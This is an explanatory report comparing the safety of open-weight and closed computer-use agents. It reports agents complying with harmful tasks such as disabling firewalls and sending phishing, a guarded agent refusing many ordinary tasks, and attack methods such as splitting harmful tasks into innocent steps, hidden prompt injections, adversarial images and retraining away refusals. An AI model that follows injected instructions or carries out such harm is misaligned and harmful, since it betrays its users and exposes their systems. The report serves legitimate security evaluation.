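Claude's advantage also shrank in systems that divide up the work. Ding and colleagues put Sonnet 4.5 in CoAct-1, which separates planning from operating the screen. The attack success rate rose from 73.0 to 92.7 percent with GPT-5 as the planner, and to 90.7 percent with Sonnet doing both jobs. In Agent S2, an earlier version of Simular's harness, the rate was 88.3 percent with GPT-5 and Sonnet.

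To find out why, the researchers took 43 tasks that Sonnet had refused on its own but CoAct-1 had carried out. Sonnet caused harm on 27.9 percent of them when given the original instructions again, and on 79.1 percent when given CoAct-1's list of small steps. A step such as typing a username looks innocent without the rest of the plan. A closed model's safety results therefore may not hold in someone else's harness, even though the weights are the same. *EvoRiskBench* (2026), a security test for agents that work with files and other outside content, runs three models, including the open DeepSeek V4 Pro, in each of three harnesses, which is one way to measure this effect.

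### Tests with different results

Jones and colleagues found a much smaller difference between open and closed agents. They started from ordinary OSWorld tasks and changed the wording slightly until Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Opus 4.5 did something unsafe. In one task, the user wants a restricted account on a computer that people can log in to remotely. The reworded task led an agent to turn on password logins for every account, which made the whole machine easier to attack.

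After people checked 117 of these instructions, the researchers tried each one three times on other agents. The table gives the percentage of instructions that led to unsafe behaviour at least once.

| Agent | Weights | Unsafe at least once |
|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-32B | Open | 35.0 |
| EvoCUA-8B | Open | 37.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 41.0 |
| OpenCUA-32B | Open | 43.6 |
| OpenCUA-7B | Open | 47.0 |
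| Operator | Closed | 48.7 |
| OpenCUA-72B | Open | 53.8 |

Jones and colleagues are generous in taking EvoCUA's figures as a sign that open agents have made remarkable progress in safety. EvoCUA-32B did better than Sonnet 4.5 by only seven instructions out of 117. The researchers had also chosen the instructions because they worked on Claude models, so Sonnet may have been unusually vulnerable to them.

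The results don't necessarily contradict OS-BLIND's. In OS-BLIND, an agent often has to refuse or abandon the task to avoid harm. An agent that never refuses can still do fairly well in this test, because it can finish the task safely by taking a narrower action, such as changing the settings for one account.

The ranking also changed when Ding and colleagues ran two older benchmarks, OS-Harm and VPI-Bench. VPI-Bench tests prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text or images where an agent will read them, to make it follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. The open agents had an extra prompt telling them to watch for harmful actions, while the Claude models had only their built-in protections. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

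| Agent | OS-BLIND | VPI-Bench | OS-Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B with safety prompt | 94.7 | 52.1 | 37.3 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B with safety prompt | 92.0 | 19.2 | 40.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.0 | 65.3 | 9.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48.0 | 44.3 | 9.3 |

On OS-Harm, the open agents' rates were about four times Claude's. On VPI-Bench, UI-TARS-1.5-7B had the lowest rate. It is also the weakest agent in the table, which may explain the low rate, because an injection succeeds only if the agent can read and carry out the attacker's instructions.

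*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models by prompt injection without leaving any sign in the agent's final reply. Attempts succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate for the open Kimi K2 was 4.8 percent.

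Four of the 13 models had open weights, but only one of those, Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, could read images and so take part in the computer-use scenarios. The competition therefore provides little evidence about open computer-use agents. Dziemian and colleagues later tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The attacks worked 53 percent of the time on Qwen3 VL, 51 percent on Amazon's closed Nova 1 Premier and 2.5 percent on Opus 4.5. Open models were generally among the more vulnerable, but some closed ones were no better.

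### US government tests of open models

CAISI helped analyse the competition and has run its own hijacking tests on open models. In September 2025, it reported on three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on the most secure of the three were on average 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

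The announcement doesn't give the rates behind that ratio. Rises from 1 to 12 percent and from 8 to 96 percent are both twelvefold, but they would mean very different risks for a user. The comparison was also between countries, and in the same announcement the Commerce Secretary called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". One of the four US models in the evaluation, OpenAI's gpt-oss, has open weights too. The result is evidence that DeepSeek's models were easy to hijack in 2025, but not that open models in general are.

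GLM-5.2 did much better in July 2026. CAISI placed it in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents, where an attacker had hidden instructions. The agent worked through software tools instead of a screen and mouse. From 31 publicly known attacks, CAISI picked the ones that worked best against each model in a trial round. None of the selected attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

CAISI then used software that searches for new attacks against a particular model. The software needed more rounds to find a successful attack on GLM-5.2 than on the other open models tested, but fewer than on the closed US models. This second test covered only one harmful task and one place to hide the attack, but it still shows why a perfect score against known attacks isn't enough. After earlier experiments, CAISI had likewise recommended adapting attacks to each new system and trying them more than once.

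The closed models in these security tests had their companies' safeguards switched on, while the open models ran with no added protection. This is a fair comparison of what a customer gets from OpenAI with what someone gets by downloading GLM-5.2 and running it alone, but it can't show how much of the difference comes from the models themselves. The benchmark is private, so outsiders can't repeat the tests exactly, although they can download GLM-5.2 and test it themselves.

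CAISI notes that Z.ai published no agent security results of its own. For GLM-5.2, at least, outsiders supplied safety evidence that the developer did not.

### When a weak agent looks safe

An agent causes harm only if it both sets out on a harmful course and manages to complete it. The chance of harm is therefore

chance of pursuing the harm × chance of completing it once pursued.

Safety training can reduce the first number, but it is the agent's lack of skill that reduces the second, so a more capable version of the same agent may lose that protection.

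*Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) measured separately whether agents pursued a bad outcome and whether they achieved it. Its benchmark, BLIND-ACT, has 90 tasks in which a sensible agent would stop, check or ask. In one, the user wants to protect confidential files by giving everyone permission to read and change them. In another, the user asks the agent to run a script that tidies a folder, but the folder contains two scripts and the wrong one deletes everything. An AI judge assessed both measures, and its verdicts matched people's about 94 percent of the time on a sample of runs.

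| Model | Weights | Pursued harm | Completed it | Completed, as a share of pursued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | Open | 88.8% | 17.7% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open | 84.4% | 21.1% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 95.5% | 57.7% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 85.5% | 45.5% | 53% |
| OpenAI's computer-use model | Closed | 73.3% | 43.3% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Closed | 65.5% | 35.5% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | 63.3% | 38.9% | 61% |

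The two small open models pursued harm in more than 84 percent of tasks but usually failed to finish, so they would rank as the safest in the table if completed harm were the only measure. If Qwen2.5-7B became as good as Claude Opus 4 at completing what it started, and nothing else changed, it would cause harm in about 52 percent of tasks instead of 21. GPT-5, a closed model, pursued harm about as often as Qwen2.5-7B, so keeping a model closed doesn't ensure that it pursues harm less often.

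The same problem affects comparisons among closed models. *RedTeamCUA* tests prompt injection on a desktop connected to copies of real web services. In one set of 50 tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fully carried out the attacker's instructions 50 percent of the time. In 15 of the tasks, it never reached the page where the attack was hidden. When the researchers placed it on that page, the attack success rate rose to 100 percent.

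Later Claude models navigated more easily, and the attack success rate in the full version of the test reached 83 percent with Claude Opus 4.5. The rate fell to 50 percent with Opus 4.6 because that model detected the attack in half of the tasks, not because it navigated poorly, so the drop was a real improvement in safety.

*SkillSafetyBench* (2026) corrects for weak agents in another way. One of its measures counts attacks only when the agent also completed the user's task. Of the models tested in OpenAI's Codex harness, including GPT-5.5, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 had the highest attack success rate on this measure. The correction is imperfect because each model completes a different set of tasks. A weak model may complete only the easy ones, where attacks could be easier or harder to resist.

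Incompetence can't explain the open agents' high harm rates in OS-BLIND, because it would, if anything, have lowered them. Ding and colleagues found that larger open agents tended to do more harm, apparently because they were better at finishing tasks. OpenCUA-72B did slightly less harm than the 32-billion-parameter version in a few categories, but judging from its recordings, it seems to have become confused partway through. The gap between these open agents and Claude is therefore probably real, and it might be wider if the agents were equally skilled.

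### Which agents researchers test

Open weights make testing easier, but researchers also want to test the agents that people use most. The table gives model counts for the five main studies above.

| Study | Open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| OS-BLIND, agents working alone | 6 | 2 |
| Jones and colleagues | 5 | 5 |
| BLIND-ACT | 3 | 6 |
| Hijacking competition, computer-use scenarios | 1 | 9 |
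| *RedTeamCUA*, main tests | 0 | 4 |

Across the five studies, closed models outnumber open ones 26 to 15, counting a model once for each study that includes it. These studies give no sign that closed agents go without outside testing, though five studies are not a survey of the whole field. *RedTeamCUA* focuses on the most advanced agents because people are most likely to deploy them. Its researchers rejected UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the best open agent they could get, because it struggled to open files and find web pages.

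The open agents tested are mostly small or specialised. None of the five studies includes Kimi K2.6, which had the highest verified OSWorld score of any open model, or the much larger Kimi K3. CAISI has published a preliminary evaluation of Kimi K3, but it measures the model's skill at developing software exploits, not its resistance to attacks while using a computer. The high harm rates in OS-BLIND therefore come from agents well behind the best open ones, and may not apply to those.

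Results for closed agents go out of date when companies replace their models. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) points out that many widely quoted attack rates concern GPT-4o, the retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or the most vulnerable model in a study. The paper's own versions of four well-known attacks failed in all 40 attempts on newer models.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. With 40 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 9 percent. Some of the original studies also used software to improve their attacks automatically, and handwritten versions may be weaker. Testing the handwritten attacks on the original models would help show whether they are weaker, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet is retired, and outsiders have no copy of it.

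### Findings that needed an open model

Almost all the results so far came from watching what agents did, which is possible with a closed model too. Some safety research requires access to a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it uses to represent what it reads on a screen. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to detect a particular condition from those numbers. Companies that sell access to models don't give customers the activations, so outsiders do this work on downloaded models.

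*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) uses probes to detect prompt injection in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, the model from which XLANG trained OpenCUA. The attacks appear in a banner on the screenshot, in the text of the accessibility tree, or in the output of a software tool. At each step, the researchers record 107,520 numbers from six points inside the model. An AUC of 1 means that a probe separates attacked runs from clean ones perfectly. Even a score of 0.998 needs further checks, because a probe could reach it by detecting that the screen has an extra banner, whatever the banner contains.

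Other researchers have tried to act on such signals. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) uses a probe to detect when an agent has read an injected instruction, then inserts a few words at the start of the model's reasoning. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) uses software that checks for impossible requests of the kind found in BLIND-ACT, then changes the activations to make the agent more likely to stop.

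A defence called MirrorGuard needs less access than these methods, but still more than Anthropic gives its customers. It monitors the screen and the agent's reasoning, and rewrites the reasoning if it detects danger. Ding and colleagues could use it with UI-TARS and EvoCUA but not with Claude, because they couldn't access Claude's raw reasoning. On OS-BLIND, EvoCUA-8B's attack success rate was 94.7 percent with a safety prompt and 16.0 percent with MirrorGuard. But the guarded agent also refused 17 of 36 ordinary OSWorld tasks.

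Anthropic and OpenAI can do this kind of research on their own models, with better access than any outsider. Open weights let people without ties to the developer do it too and check one another's work. But a result from Qwen2.5-VL may not hold for a larger model with different training, and open weights also help people who want to develop attacks.

### Whether tests lead to fixes

There is little evidence that outside tests lead developers to fix their agents. The clearest route from testing to fixes is the hijacking competition, whose organisers gave the participating companies the successful attacks on their own models and on open models to help make future models more robust. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI received the full set. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes plans to use the data to improve CAISI's own tests.

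Newer closed models have become harder to attack. Sixteen percent of the competition's collected attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 also improved on Opus 4.5 in *RedTeamCUA*. These results don't show that a particular outside test caused the improvement, and Google and Anthropic both run their own tests. None of these studies documents a developer fixing an already released open model in response to testers' findings.

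The competition kept its attacks on closed models private but released 95 successful attacks on the open model Qwen3 VL, choosing ones that hadn't worked on any closed model. Researchers can use these attacks to build defences, but attackers can also use them against anyone running Qwen3 VL. Alibaba, which develops Qwen, is not among the companies that Dziemian and colleagues name as partners.

When a company improves a closed model on its own servers, its customers can get the change without doing anything. An open developer has to publish new weights, and people who downloaded the old ones must choose to replace them. But users of an open agent can also improve it themselves without waiting for the developer. Ding and colleagues added MirrorGuard to EvoCUA, and anyone else who runs the agent could do the same.

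## What risks does broad access add?

Someone who downloads an agent's weights can change its behaviour, run it where its developer can't monitor it and keep it permanently. The case against open releases rests mostly on these three facts. They don't show how much harm a release causes, because people committed fraud and broke into computers before agents existed. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue for assessing marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what people could already do with closed models and ordinary software.

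### Control after release

A company that hosts an agent decides which requests the agent should refuse. A user who has the weights can train those refusals away or run the model in a different harness. Customers can also weaken refusals in some closed models through fine-tuning, which OpenAI, for example, has sold for some of its models. But the company still runs the altered model and can switch it off.

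The company that hosts a closed agent receives every screenshot the agent works from, so it has a chance to notice if one account files hundreds of insurance claims under different names. When someone runs a copy of an open model on their own machine, nobody else receives the screenshots. Many people rent large open models from hosting services, which could watch for misuse, so the loss of monitoring is greatest for models small enough to run on people's own hardware.

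A developer can stop offering an agent for download but can't delete the copies people already have. Licence terms do little to control who uses those copies because they are hard to enforce, as Meta found in 2023 when it tried to limit its first LLaMA model to approved users. A developer therefore has to judge an agent's dangers before releasing it, including those from abilities that users might add later.

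### Compliance with harmful tasks

*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested what agents do when a user asks for something harmful. Its benchmark, CUAHarm, has 52 tasks on a Linux computer, such as turning off the firewall, deleting system logs or changing a company's revenue figure in a document. A program inspects the machine afterwards, so an agent scores only if it has done the damage. The models typed commands in a terminal, and the researchers used no special wording to get round refusals. The table gives results for seven of the nine models, in percent.

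| Model | Weights | Completed | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 90.4 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Closed | 84.6 | 0.0 |
| Mistral Large 2 | Open | 80.8 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open | 65.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | 59.6 | 30.8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Closed | 53.8 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 42.3 | 55.8 |

Closed models had both the highest and the lowest completion rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 47 of the 52 tasks and refused one, so in August 2025 someone who wanted help with this kind of work would have gotten more of it by paying for Gemini than by downloading Llama.

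Refusals by GPT-5 and the Claude models prevented harm. When Tian and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet harmless versions of the same tasks, it refused none and its success rate rose from 59.6 to 82.7 percent. This 23-point difference roughly measures how much an attacker would gain by removing the model's refusals. Llama 3.3 70B refused only five tasks, so removing its refusals would raise its success rate by at most 10 points.

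Safety training for conversation carried over poorly to computer use. The researchers also tried 52 requests of a kind chatbots normally refuse, such as writing fake news. Llama 3.3 70B fulfilled 10 percent of them as a chatbot and 44 percent as an agent with a terminal. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the figures were 4 and 21 percent.

Agents did less damage when they had to use a screen and mouse. GPT-5's completion rate halved to 21 percent and Llama 3.3's fell to 17 percent, as agents opened the wrong programs and got stuck in them. But Llama 3.3 is a text model, so its result is weak evidence about newer open agents built to read screenshots. ByteDance's UI-TARS-1.5, which was built to read them, completed 42 percent of the tasks and refused two of them.

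More recent models still carry out harmful tasks when the harm isn't stated. *SEAM* (2026) tested 11 models on OSWorld's desktop with tasks where the request and each screen are harmless alone but harmful in combination. Models widely carried out harms that they refused when the request stated them. They could recognise the danger but still fail to act on it. The closed models that avoided the harm did so largely by doing less. A harmful task made up of harmless-looking parts can therefore get past a closed agent's refusals too, which reduces the advantage of altering an open one.

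### Refusals after further training

Developers can weaken an agent's refusals without meaning to. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined seven chat models after further training on harmless data. Twenty-one training runs used Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers, and a low-compute method that trains only a small set of added weights. All 21 resulting models complied with harmful requests more often than before, by a median of 22 percentage points.

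Training on data for one narrow task mostly left refusals intact, although training on school maths problems raised one model's compliance with harmful requests by 23 to 35 percentage points. Retraining all the weights weakened refusals more than the method that uses less compute, and the resulting models complied with 41 to 84 percent of harmful requests. Repeat runs with the same model and data differed by as much as 26 points, so a developer who finds refusals intact after one run can't assume they will be intact after the next.

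Those were chat models, but Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, found a similar effect in agents. Training on harmless agent tasks made models more likely to carry out harmful ones and less likely to refuse. This may help explain why the specialised open agents in OS-BLIND refused nothing. Their developers had trained general models to finish computer tasks, and that training may have made the models less likely to refuse.

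Training can also strengthen refusals. In *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026), an agent complied with 75 percent of the fraud requests in the AgentHarm test before safety training and 14.1 percent afterwards. A developer could therefore release an agent that refuses most fraud requests, but anyone who downloads it could retrain it to comply.

### Ability copied from closed models

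An altered agent is dangerous only if it is also capable, and a small open model can learn some of a closed model's ability by imitating it. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues recorded GPT-5.5 carrying out desktop tasks and trained Qwen3.5-4B on 5,000 recordings that passed the checkers. The small model's success rate on 332 OSWorld tasks rose from 22.6 to 44.8 percent. The team repeated the experiment with recordings from an open model, Qwen3.5-27B.

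| Source of the recordings | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No recordings | 22.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B (open) | 34.5% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 37.2% | 44.8% |

The rise from 22.6 to 44.8 percent reflects both the recordings and the reasoning. With reasoning on both sides of the comparison, GPT-5.5's recordings added 17.7 points and the open model's added 8.3. Without reasoning, the two sources were less than three points apart, so most of GPT-5.5's lead over the open model as a teacher came from its reasoning. That reasoning was a single line of thought the researchers had asked GPT-5.5 to write at each step, since the recordings didn't include its internal reasoning.

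Training on about 2,000 browser recordings raised the same small model's score on copies of real websites from 14.8 to 60.0 percent. Practice with automatic feedback then raised it to 72.8 percent. On desktop tasks, the model still scored 23 points below GPT-5.5. The desktop test used the same applications as the training, so the gains may not extend to unfamiliar software.

The team has published its recordings, including 32,810 from GPT-5.5, so other groups can attempt the same work without paying OpenAI for recordings. OpenAI has kept GPT-5.5's weights private, but some of the model's capabilities have already spread.

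### Security tasks on one graphics processor

Small models have also become useful for finding ways to crash software. In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) ran 12 versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on a single graphics processor with 96 gigabytes of memory. Each agent received a program's source code and a description of a known flaw, and had to produce a file that crashed the flawed version but not the repaired one. These agents typed commands and did not use a screen.

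Each model attempted ten tasks three times, succeeding in 12 to 21 of its 30 runs. Qwen3.5-4B, whose weights take up 8 gigabytes, succeeded in 14, and Qwen3.8-27B in 21. Compressing the weights of Qwen3.5-27B from 54 gigabytes to 14 made no clear difference, with 18 successes before and 19 after. By contrast, in an early study that García-Carrasco and colleagues cite, eight open models exploited none of a set of recently disclosed flaws, while GPT-4 exploited most.

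The tasks in the two studies differ, and crashing a program is easier than breaking into it. Every model solved most of the six easier tasks, so only four tasks separated strong models from weak ones. The researchers' results show that a model running on one processor can now do useful security work. But they tested no closed model, so the results don't show how much an open model adds for someone who could pay for a closed one.

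### Fraud through web forms

Kapoor and colleagues propose a six-step framework. An analyst identifies the threat, describes the existing risk and the existing defences, looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily people could defend against it, and states what remains uncertain. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the studies incomplete. Web-form fraud is a good case for applying the framework to computer-use agents, because these agents routinely fill in forms.

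A small group with a list of stolen identities can already file false claims for refunds or benefits on public websites, by hand or with scripts that type prepared answers into a known form. Scripts are fast and cost almost nothing to run, but someone has to write one for each form and repair it whenever the form changes.

D'Oro and colleagues built a replay script that matched the model it copied on OSWorld, where the starting screens stay the same, but failed almost completely on DigiWorld, where they vary. A script is the better tool for a fraudster who wants to submit one form ten thousand times, but an agent adds more when the fraudster wants to submit many different forms only a few times each.

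Most existing defences work the same way whether a person or an agent fills in the form. Websites can check identities, limit the number of claims from one address and delay payments. Some already block automated visitors, as several did during OSWorld tests. If an agent is hosted, the company that runs it could add another defence.

| | Ordinary script | Agent on the user's own machine | Hosted closed agent |
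|---|---|---|---|
| New or redesigned forms | Usually fails | Sometimes copes | Copes more often |
| Refusals | None | Often few, and the user can remove them | Some, if the request looks harmful |
| Who could notice a pattern | The websites | The websites | The websites and the provider |
| Who could cut off access | The websites | The websites | The websites and the provider |
| Cost of one more form | Almost nothing | Computing time | Usage fees |

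Refusals probably matter less here than monitoring. A false claim looks much like a true one, and an agent usually can't tell that the name on it is stolen. Kapoor and colleagues describe the same difficulty with searches for software flaws, which may be attacks or a security team's normal work. But the provider can see when one customer is filing claims for hundreds of people.

It is unclear how well providers would use that advantage. In CUAHarm, AI monitors typically caught 65 to 85 percent of the harmful computer tasks, but they judged each task separately, and most of the requests were openly malicious. Hundreds of ordinary-looking claims would be harder to spot individually, though perhaps easier if a monitor reviewed them together.

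The added risk also depends on how often the agent succeeds. On WebArena's browser tasks, the best open model in CUA-Lite's tests succeeded a little more than half as often as the best closed ones. Open models do better on WebVoyager, but 622 of its 643 tasks leave the website unchanged, so it hardly tests actions like submitting a form. A fraudster can tolerate more failures than an honest user, because a rejected claim does them little harm unless it draws attention.

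Websites could respond by demanding stronger proof of identity, which would hinder scripts and agents but also honest applicants. This evidence suggests that a downloaded agent has an advantage over a script when the forms vary. It is less capable than a closed agent, and its main attraction is that no provider monitors its use. None of these studies measured the cost per accepted claim for a script, a downloaded agent, a hosted agent and a person. Comparing those costs would show how large the added risk is.

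### Images that mislead an agent

Access to the weights also helps people attack someone else's agent. With a closed model, an attacker can only send inputs and look at the replies, and the provider may notice. With the weights, an attacker can calculate how small changes to an image would affect the model's next action, then test the image in private. The finished image can look ordinary to a person.

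Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, put images like this in a desktop background and a social media post. When agents built on Meta's Llama 3.2 vision models took a screenshot that included one, they produced commands to fill up the computer's memory or open a pornographic website. The first images failed as soon as anything else on the screen changed. The researchers then made images using a range of requests and screens, and these worked at least 75 percent of the time on new ones.

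A single image could mislead three Llama models, but it failed on a fourth that the researchers hadn't used to create it, even though that model came from the same Llama 3.2 family. An attacker using this method would need to know or guess which model a victim's agent runs on.

Attacks with a more modest aim have worked more widely. In *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, Seip and Hein (2026) altered product photos in a mock online shop to influence which of five products an agent chose. Across four open models, agents picked the target product 83.7 percent of the time when its photo was altered and 20.7 percent when it was not. On a mock accommodation site with eight listings, the rates were 50.5 and 11.2 percent.

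Seip and Hein then tried the photos on four models that other developers had fine-tuned from two of the attacked models. The photos worked almost as well as before on three of them, and between 35 and 58 percent of the time on the fourth, NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason2. So a company that builds an agent on Qwen3-VL and keeps its own version secret may still be exposed, because an attacker can prepare the image on the public original. Photos made to work on three open models at once had almost no effect on two small closed models from Google and OpenAI.

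Altered images can also mislead larger closed models. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made such images with public versions of CLIP, an older and much smaller kind of model that matches pictures with captions, without using the target models. The images misled ten leading closed models 77.1 percent of the time on average, making them respond as if the image showed a scene the researchers had chosen.

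Making an agent misread a picture is much less serious than taking control of its computer. In Seip and Hein's shop, an earlier attack based on CLIP worked no better than an unaltered photo. But Nie and colleagues did not need any agent's weights, so keeping an agent closed gives it little protection against this kind of deception.

Handwritten attacks transferred differently in the hijacking competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, where contestants had no access to model weights. Attacks that had beaten the open model Qwen3 VL never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and worked 1 percent of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but succeeded 25 to 64 percent of the time on more vulnerable models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time on each of the other models. Practising on Qwen3 VL would have helped an attacker against other weak models, but hardly at all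 against the strongest closed ones.

### Incidents and demonstrations

All the attacks and harmful tasks described so far were demonstrations. Tian and colleagues ran theirs on an isolated machine, Seip and Hein built their own shop, and García-Carrasco and colleagues used flaws that already had fixes. These studies show what agents can do when researchers set them up for it. None traces a crime to a downloaded computer-use agent, but that wasn't their purpose. Police files or banks' fraud records would be better places to look for such cases.

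Kapoor and colleagues cite documented cases in which people used open image generators to make sexual images of others without consent, and they consider the marginal risk substantial. The software can run on a phone or laptop, and once someone has trained a version on pictures of a particular person, people without technical skill can use it.

In early 2024, however, they knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used an open model to automate searches for software flaws. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools for this, but it was unclear whether the tools used open models. That assessment is almost three years old and predates every open agent discussed here.

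Counts of known incidents are also likely to understate the role of open agents. A company that hosts an agent can find misuse in its own records and report it. A website that receives a false claim gets only browser traffic, so its operators usually can't tell which model, if any, was behind it. Even if criminals used open and closed agents equally, more of the known cases would probably involve closed ones.

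### Help for defenders

People who protect computers can download the same agents. García-Carrasco and colleagues chose local models partly because a laboratory with an unrepaired flaw has good reason not to send the source code to an outside company. Reproducing a crash is an early step towards fixing it, so a model that succeeds in 21 of 30 runs is useful not only to attackers but also to the program's maintainers, who have the authority to change the program.

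AI has already found and repaired flaws in real software. García-Carrasco and colleagues cite a system that found 28 flaws, six of them previously unknown, and repaired 14 without human help. The system came from a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Its results support the view that AI helps defenders, but they aren't evidence that defenders need open weights to benefit.

Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk of automated flaw-finding as low partly because defenders can run the same searches before attackers do. They state that this assumes defenders have better access to the best tools, invest in using them and repair what they find. A large software company may meet those conditions, but a small organisation with old software and no security staff may not. A capable free model could help that organisation's attackers more than the organisation itself.

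Open weights also let outsiders find weaknesses in agents and publish them. Seip and Hein released their code and called on developers of open models to make their models resistant to altered photos. Neither they nor an attacker could have made those photos without the weights.

The argument that open access helps defenders is weaker for web-form fraud. A benefits office could run an open agent on its own forms to see how far it gets. But the form may have no flaw to fix, because an agent can file a false claim by using the form as intended. The office would still have to find out whether the person named on the claim had made it.

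## What happened when the public adopted an open agent?

OpenClaw is a personal assistant that people run on their own computers and instruct through chat apps such as Telegram and Slack. It can run commands, change files, control a web browser and use stored passwords. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, began it as a weekend project in November 2025 and published the code under the MIT licence. By August 26, 2026, it had about 388,000 stars (public bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub, and other people had copied the code there 81,000 times, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*. GitHub calls it the fastest-growing project in the site's history. The number of stars doesn't show how many people use OpenClaw, but internet scans have found tens of thousands of running copies.

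OpenClaw fits the term "computer-use agent" more loosely than OpenCUA does, because it works mostly through commands and software tools, and the browser is just one of several tools it uses. Some early reports call it Clawdbot or Moltbot. Steinberger changed the name from Clawdbot to Moltbot on January 27, 2026, after a trademark complaint from Anthropic, and then to OpenClaw a few days later.

### Public code and a separate model

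When a message arrives, OpenClaw's gateway program checks the sender and passes the message to a language model. If the model's output includes an action, such as running a command, another program on the user's machine carries it out. All of this code is public. The model is separate, and users can choose Claude, one of OpenAI's GPT models, DeepSeek or a model on their own machine. OpenClaw is therefore an open harness, like Agent S, but anyone who connects it to Claude or GPT is using a closed model.

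Outsiders can check the code that decides who may give the agent orders and which commands need approval, but they can't look inside Claude to learn why it followed instructions in a malicious email. A company that hosts the model can still watch for misuse.

### One flaw, found twice

In January 2026, two security companies independently found the same serious flaw in OpenClaw's control page, which the user opens in a browser. The page stores a token, a secret string that works like a password. A link to the page could specify which gateway to connect to, and the page would connect and send the token without asking the user. Anyone who got a user to click a doctored link could collect the token and take over the agent. OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10.

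Running OpenClaw only on a home computer didn't protect people, because the gateway accepted connections started by any website. A malicious page could therefore reach it through the victim's browser. Anyone with the token could also turn off the prompts that ask the user to approve dangerous commands.

One company, depthfirst, found the flaw by scanning the code. Its report, *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026), explains that the scanner followed the gateway address through three files and detected that individually safe steps leaked the token when combined. The other company, Ethiack, gave its AI tester only the address of a running copy. According to Branquinho's *One-click RCE on OpenClaw in under 2 hours with an Autonomous Hacking Agent* (2026), the test began at 1:21 p.m. on January 26, and the AI had confirmed the flaw by 3:05. Ethiack reported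 it that evening and submitted a proposed fix the next day. The maintainers had repaired the main code by the evening of January 28, about 51 hours after the report.

Public code probably wasn't necessary for finding this flaw. Ethiack's tester read some source code, but it recovered that code from files the control page sends to every visitor's browser, and closed web products can leak code the same way. The public repository helped more with the repair. Ethiack could write a fix itself and hand it to the maintainers, which an outsider who finds a flaw in a closed agent can't do.

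Users then had very little time to update. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* dates the first public disclosure to February 3, after the release of the fixed version, 2026.1.29. But depthfirst published its account on February 1, and Branquinho's account, which links to working attack code, is dated January 29.

### Many eyes

Supporters of open source have long argued that public code is safer because many people can inspect it. In the 1990s, the programmer Eric Raymond put it this way: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Steinberger makes the same case for OpenClaw in a post on its website. He grants that no system that runs tools and holds passwords is safe by default, but credits openness for how quickly the agent improved.

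Outsiders found many flaws in OpenClaw. In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) counted 470 advisories, or notices of security flaws, between January 31 and April 15. There were 73 by February 16, another 150 by the end of February, and 247 more in the following six weeks.

| Part of OpenClaw | What it does | Advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Connects the other parts and checks access | 121 |
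| Chat connections | Receive messages from 15 platforms | 119 |
| Command rules | Decide which commands may run | 77 |
| Tool dispatch | Turns the model's requests into actions | 69 |
| Container | Separates the agent's commands from the rest of the machine | 39 |
| Add-on distribution | Brings in other people's extensions | 28 |
| Model's context | Holds the text the model reads | 11 |
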